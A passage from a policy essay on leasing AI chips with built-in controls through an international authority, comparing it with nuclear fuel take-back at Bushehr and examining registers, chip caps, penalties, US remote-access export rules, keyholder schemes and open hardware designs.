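A leasing authority would have more control over this than the countries in Gan's model because it supplies the chips. It could keep each member's total computing power constant. But if it gives members faster chips in exchange for their old ones, as a lease might well do, each new fleet will be more dangerous to lose than the last.

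Breakdowns would shrink a seized fleet only slowly. At Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. If one failure in ten ruined a chip, the state would lose less than 2% of its fleet in a year. Even if every failure ruined a chip, the state would still have more than 80,000 chips after a year, plus a growing supply of spare parts.

Firmware updates are more useful before the seizure than after it, because a state that had already taken the fleet would stop installing them. Before the seizure, a method that worked on the sample chips might fail after an update, and the state would have to redo part of its work. Regular updates could therefore restore some of the warning that secret preparation removes, though they would not help if the weakness was in the circuits.

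Once the seized chips use up any remaining allowance, their lapsed licences keep them idle until the state refits them. With Petrie's security blocks, a chip loses that allowance when it loses power, so the state could not move the chips to a safer place without stopping them. Lapsing licences don't make the warning longer, but they make it more useful, because the state gets little work from the chips while others prepare.

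The state's main advantage is that it can keep what the chips produce. Ansari notes that no physical limits comparable to those on fissile material prevent people from copying a finished model, although copying the largest models, which can reach terabytes, may be somewhat easier to notice. If other governments forced the state to return the fleet on day 146, it could hand over every chip and still have a model on the scale of Grok 4, which it could run on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

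Such a model might also shorten the next breakout. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a country with AI systems able to automate AI research might need very little time to break out, even with limited computing power. It suggests that countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which it says would be difficult to verify.

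## What else would a lease need besides the built-in controls?

A lease would also need inspectors, a count of every chip, a limit on how many chips each country holds, a duty to return them, and penalties that members have agreed on in advance. Nuclear suppliers and their governments adopted similar conditions because the fuel's composition did not fully determine what a customer could do with it.

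### What nuclear suppliers added

Governments have tried to control enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as the fuel itself. IAEA inspectors check the sites and materials that a country declares. Some agreements restrict enrichment or reprocessing, and some suppliers take the used fuel back so that its plutonium leaves the country.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers combined these measures. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. These limits covered both composition and quantity, as the 1946 consultants' rule did. Iran also said it intended to ship out all its used fuel and would not reprocess any for 15 years, according to NTI, a nuclear security research group in Washington.

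### Taking back the fuel from Bushehr

Suppliers had relied on the fuel's composition as the built-in control for Iran's small research reactor in Tehran. PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010) reports that Argentina agreed in 1987 to provide a new core so that the reactor could run on 20% enriched uranium instead of 90%. The power reactor at Bushehr posed a different problem because it would produce far more plutonium. Russia signed a contract in January 1995 to build it under IAEA safeguards within 55 months, but did not finish until August 2010.

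Russia agreed in February 2005 to supply the fuel on condition that Iran return it after use (DW, *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal*, 2005). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia would supply about 100 tonnes and that Iran would pay to send the used fuel back in around ten years. Roughly 1% of used fuel from such a reactor is plutonium, so 100 tonnes would contain about a tonne. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for one bomb.

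Iran first rejected the return requirement, and Digges (2005), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported that Iran had repeatedly put off signing because of it. Russian officials then overstated what the requirement achieved. They said that it eliminated any possibility of military use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant*. Critics replied that Iran could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, break its agreement with Russia and process the fuel itself.

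Russia did state a penalty in advance. According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2005), President Putin told President Bush that Russia would stop assisting Iran if Iran kept the used fuel. The threat gave Iran some reason to comply because a power station needs new fuel regularly. A government that valued the plutonium in the used fuel more than the electricity could have ignored the threat.

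The clause also covered only what Russia supplied. Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia fuels Iran's atomic bid* thought that the fuel deal added safeguards, and that Iran was more likely to gain a weapons capability through its own efforts. Digges called the return of the fuel "somewhat academic" once Iran had announced plans in 2003 to revive its uranium programme.

The arrangement has lasted, at least on paper. An interim agreement of November 2013 gave IAEA inspectors round-the-clock access to the plant, according to NTI. In April 2015 the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom confirmed that a 2005 protocol still provided for the fuel's return to Russia for reprocessing (TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*). The United States left the wider nuclear deal in 2018, but Russia's return clause did not depend on that deal. Although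 the terms are widely reported, reports of an actual shipment are hard to find. Bushehr therefore shows that a supplier can persuade a reluctant government to accept take-back, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such a government will hand the material over when it is due.

Take-back would also do less for chips than it does at Bushehr, where it removes the plutonium, because a member that returned every chip on time could still keep the models it had trained. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with guarantee processors might block the transfer of a powerful model's parameters to any device outside an approved group. A lease would need such a rule as well as a duty to return the hardware, and the rule would be only as strong as the control that enforced it.

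### Counting and visiting the chips

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed that its Authority plan operations so that inspectors could audit them easily. The Authority might leave a uranium deposit in the ground because the mine would be hard to audit, or choose one method of separating isotopes because it was easier to control. A chip authority could likewise insist on installing its chips in a few large data centres, each with one entrance and a fixed layout, and refuse to scatter them among hundreds of small offices.

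The register would have to include more than leased chips, because a country could break the agreement with hardware it had bought or made. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to five kinds of registered item.

| Registered item | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| AI chips with built-in controls | The registered owner still has them, and they show no sign of tampering |
| AI chips without controls | Nobody has gathered them into a powerful unregistered cluster |
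| Data centres | They contain no unregistered AI clusters |
| Chip factories | They are not making unregistered AI chips |
| Chip-making equipment | It is still in the registered factory, on the registered production line |

The last two rows address the weakness experts saw in the Bushehr deal, because they cover what a country might produce for itself. A lease alone would not give the authority the right to enter a chip factory, so members would have to grant that right separately. The countries with the most advanced factories would give up the most privacy.

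Aarne and Petrie suggest starting the register with a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect it to find nearly all existing AI chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them. They concede that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre, partly because a government can press companies to falsify their records. They expect national intelligence agencies to search for such sites, for example by looking into unexplained new buildings or AI researchers who suddenly change their habits.

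An agency's suspicions would be of little use unless inspectors could act on them. The 1946 consultants proposed that the Authority take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country concerned to let inspectors in. They admitted that this raised "a host of questions". One is how long the process would take. In the earlier example, inspectors had only four months to find the secret work if other governments needed a year to respond to a breach. A three-month hearing would use up most of that time.

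### How many chips a country could lease

A cap on the number of leased chips limits the damage if every other safeguard fails. An authority could set the cap by estimating how long a country would need to complete a forbidden training run if it seized and unlocked all its leased chips.

One chip running at the useful speed in the earlier examples, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, does about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, so about 40,000 chips would need a year to complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. A country could do a lot of useful work with 40,000 chips. But for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the European Union's threshold, to take a year, the authority would have to limit each country to about 800 chips, and few governments would join on those terms.

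The cap would have to include uncontrolled chips the country already owned and limit total processing power, since newer chips do more work. Members could also pool their chips. Three countries with 40,000 each could complete the larger run in four months if they broke away together. The 1946 plan relied on denaturing to guard against pooling, but a chip authority would have no such protection once its locks had failed.

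The United States has already used a relative cap. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, allowed exports of certain chips to China provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau did not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Such a cap preserves the supplier's lead, but it rises whenever the supplier's own market grows, so an agreement meant to prevent certain models from being built would need an absolute limit.

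### Penalties agreed in advance

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish enforcement that prevents a violation from enforcement that follows one, and compare them to withholding taxes from wages and collecting taxes later from people who underpaid. An operating licence, like withholding, is preventive. Penalties matter when the licence fails, and members should agree on them before anyone breaks the rules, because they would otherwise spend the warning time arguing about what to do. Baruch made the same argument in 1946 when he asked for punishments that no government could veto.

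The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on what a government expects to gain from it. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning if it cheats first. If the present balance is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13. They conclude that even a 10% perceived chance of a catastrophe, such as a major war or loss of control over AI systems, could keep both sides in the agreement. If a catastrophe is no worse than losing, that chance lowers the value of cheating to about 1.01, and a small penalty would bring it below 1.

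A government that felt certain of winning would value cheating at 1.35, even after allowing for the same chance of catastrophe, so deterring it would take a much heavier penalty. Cancelling deliveries would probably not be enough. The authority might need a large deposit that the member would forfeit if it cheated, or trade sanctions that other members had already written into their own laws.

### Keeping the chips and selling access

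The authority could avoid leasing by keeping its chips in its own data centres and selling computing time. The 1946 Authority would similarly have sold power, because its plutonium-producing reactors would have generated large amounts of it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left open how an international body would sell that power inside a national economy, and where it would put its plants so that no country gained an advantage from hosting them.

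Hosting would remove several weaknesses of a lease. A customer would have no chip to take to a laboratory and no licences to hoard, and the authority could end the customer's access in minutes. The authority would also know how many chips a job was using, which a single leased chip cannot easily determine.

Renting out chips is riskier than selling electricity. A factory that bought power from the 1946 Authority would have received no plutonium, but a customer that rents 10,000 chips can train a forbidden model on them and download it. A chip authority would still have to decide which jobs to allow, and recognising a forbidden job is difficult even for someone who controls the building.

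The leasing authority would also have to find out who its customers were, because a state that could not rent openly might use a front company or divide its work among several customers that seemed unrelated. Honest members would worry that a dispute with the authority could cut off their hospitals, banks and laboratories all at once.

The government of any country that hosts the data centres could seize them. If the authority spread a million chips evenly among 20 hosts, each host could seize 50,000. Once unlocked, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 290 days, so hosted chips would need locks too. The authority could choose only hosts it trusted, but everyone else would then depend more on those few countries.

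### The American rule on rented computing

The United States has recently had to deal with hidden customers. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not specify whether this included renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

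BIS closed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, meant to stop customers from getting round export restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). A supplier now needs an export licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A company counts as being from one of these places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

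The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip capability. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, just short of the European Union's threshold.

Several provisions address problems that a hosting authority would also face. Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator cannot escape the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. Access through an intermediary also counts. An operator that later starts serving a restricted customer needs permission even if the chips are already in place, and a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers is a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve (National Law Review's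 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

American officials controlled the hardware as well as rented computing. The same rule requires export licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give outsiders a partial inventory of the hardware.

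The rule still has gaps that an authority should avoid. It restricts customers by nationality and quantity, so it does not cover a dangerous job run by a customer from an approved country. A restricted customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across all of those chips would require linking them, which might bring them under the shared limit, but only if somebody noticed the links. An authority that ran all the data centres itself could add up each customer's use far more easily.

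Governments would be slow to sign a lease if they thought the authority could later reinterpret its terms, as BIS has done with its rules on renting out computing capacity. BIS earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

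### The lessee's fear of a foreign off-switch

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features in its chips could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. TRT World reported that Nvidia firmly denied this. When President Trump later said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

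Outsiders cannot easily check Nvidia's denial that its chips contain an off-switch. A leasing authority could not make the same denial, because its chips would stop working whenever it declined to renew their licences. It would have to persuade members to accept that off-switch and convince them that the chips had no hidden one.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra, a researcher at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, argues that governments should reject on-chip controls altogether. The first objection is "function creep", the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose. Police forces may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government could use controls meant for dangerous computing to shut down computing it merely finds inconvenient.

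Vipra also expects the controls to benefit companies. Digital locks on films and software have tied customers to particular suppliers, and temporary licences would let chip designers or the American government decide what kinds of AI others may develop. The controls would make it even harder to enter a market that has few competitors. This objection is stronger for a lease, because members would own none of their advanced chips.

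The criticism most relevant to an international agreement concerns trust. CNAS had argued that hardware controls could make new agreements possible by giving countries a reliable way to verify them. Vipra replies that if the United States imposes the controls, nobody else can confirm that it isn't also making unmonitored chips or keeping backdoors for itself. Vipra argues that trust has to come before an agreement, and that controls one country imposes on its rivals will reduce it. They will also encourage those rivals to build their own chips. The controls will then fail in their main purpose, but governments and companies will keep their new powers.

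Vipra criticizes controls that the United States imposes alone, and an authority with Chinese, American and other members would avoid part of that criticism. Countries would still have an incentive to build their own chips. That incentive would be strongest in the countries with the most engineers and money, which are also the countries an agreement most needs. An authority could weaken it by offering them better chips than they could make themselves, on terms they had helped to write.

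### Who holds the keys

No single government should be able to use the off-switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip accept an operating licence signed by any one of several major states. A member's chips would then shut down only if all of those states refused to sign. The number of signatures required determines how much protection a member has and how much power remains to enforce the lease.

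| Signatures a licence needs, out of five governments | Refusals that shut the chips down |
|---|---|
| One | Five |
| Three | Three |
| Five | One |

The most protective arrangement, in which a licence needs only one of the five governments' signatures, would let a violator keep its chips running if it had a loyal ally among the five or was one of them itself. Requiring all five signatures would let any one of those governments shut off everyone else's chips. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise, though a government that doubted it could always count on three signatures might not accept it.

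Changes to the rules on the chip need a different arrangement. Aarne and Petrie propose that every member of a small group of major states or blocs approve each firmware update, so that none of them could have new restrictions forced on it. But each update would expire after a few months, so one member could stop everyone's chips by refusing to approve the next. To prevent this, they propose letting a majority extend the old version. With three approvers, two could still withhold an extension and make demands of the third.

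Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. A group of approvers might agree to a stricter update and then secretly extend the old rules for some of their own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each government's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that the government could not approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

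Fixing the rules in advance would ease some of the fear of arbitrary treatment, because every chip would block the same computations, whoever owns it. The rules might also guarantee that small groups of chips would keep working even if the update expired during a dispute. A hospital would like that guarantee, but it would be hard to build into early versions, and a few chips are enough to run a dangerous model that has already been trained. Members could also agree that the rules may only become looser. That would reassure lessees, but the authority could not tighten the rules if a new training method made them too weak.

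Members could also choose chips that only report what they are doing and have no off-switch. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement might be more stable, because members who caught another cheating could immediately stop complying too. A country would gain less from cheating first. Enforcement would then depend entirely on detection and the agreed penalties, since a country that expelled inspectors would still have a fleet of fully working chips.

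### Open designs and what they cost

A member that suspects a hidden function would want to examine the design. Parts of such a design are already public. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open projects for security hardware, and seL4 is an open operating-system kernel. Aarne and Petrie think a design good enough for leasing could draw on these projects if the projects had more funding.

Publishing a design may not be enough to remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie point to two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which were public but still drew speculation that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened them. They therefore want designers to justify each choice to engineers from rival countries. They also think the physical enclosure may need a new joint design, because nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure will resist attack. Alternatively, each bloc could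 build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both blocs a strong incentive to make them secure.

Even if the design is sound, the factory could produce faulty chips. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc there and have someone other than the manufacturer test the chips. Independent researchers would receive randomly chosen samples to attack. Other groups, including intelligence agencies, would be allowed to try to compromise the production process and would earn a reward if they succeeded. But those agencies work for possible violators, so an agency that found a way to get altered chips through the factory might value it far more than the reward and report nothing. Using several rival agencies would help, since each would have to consider that another might report the flaw first.

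A chip authority would have less to hide than the American government had in 1946. Publishing the design of the built-in controls would not reveal how to train a dangerous model, so the authority could release it and let any competent laboratory check its claims. Attackers could study the design too, but Aarne and Petrie argue that secrecy would do little against the most important attackers, the member states, which would know how the system worked anyway. Smugglers and companies would learn more from publication than states would.

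Openness would still have drawbacks. Manufacturers often build their security features into other parts of a chip that they regard as trade secrets, so an open design might have to start from scratch. A thorough international review would take time, during which competitors would be selling faster chips without controls. Governments would also have to publish the terms of the lease, which they are sometimes reluctant to do. When Russia and Iran signed their fuel agreement, they kept the exact details confidential, so other countries could not check when the used fuel had to be returned.

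Test results are more sensitive than designs. If a team defeats the control, publishing its full method would help every member that wanted to cheat, and the authority cannot repair a flaw in the circuits of chips it has already delivered. But the authority could publish the outcome without the method, for example that five teams had tried and two had succeeded, the faster one in seven months. The Manhattan Project scientists did much the same in their statement of April 1946. For chips, a measured time to defeat the control could replace the 12-month guess used in the earlier estimate of warning time.

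The authority would be most tempted to withhold bad test results, because members might respond by demanding new chips or ceasing to trust one another. The lease could remove that choice by requiring the testers to report results directly to every member by a fixed date.
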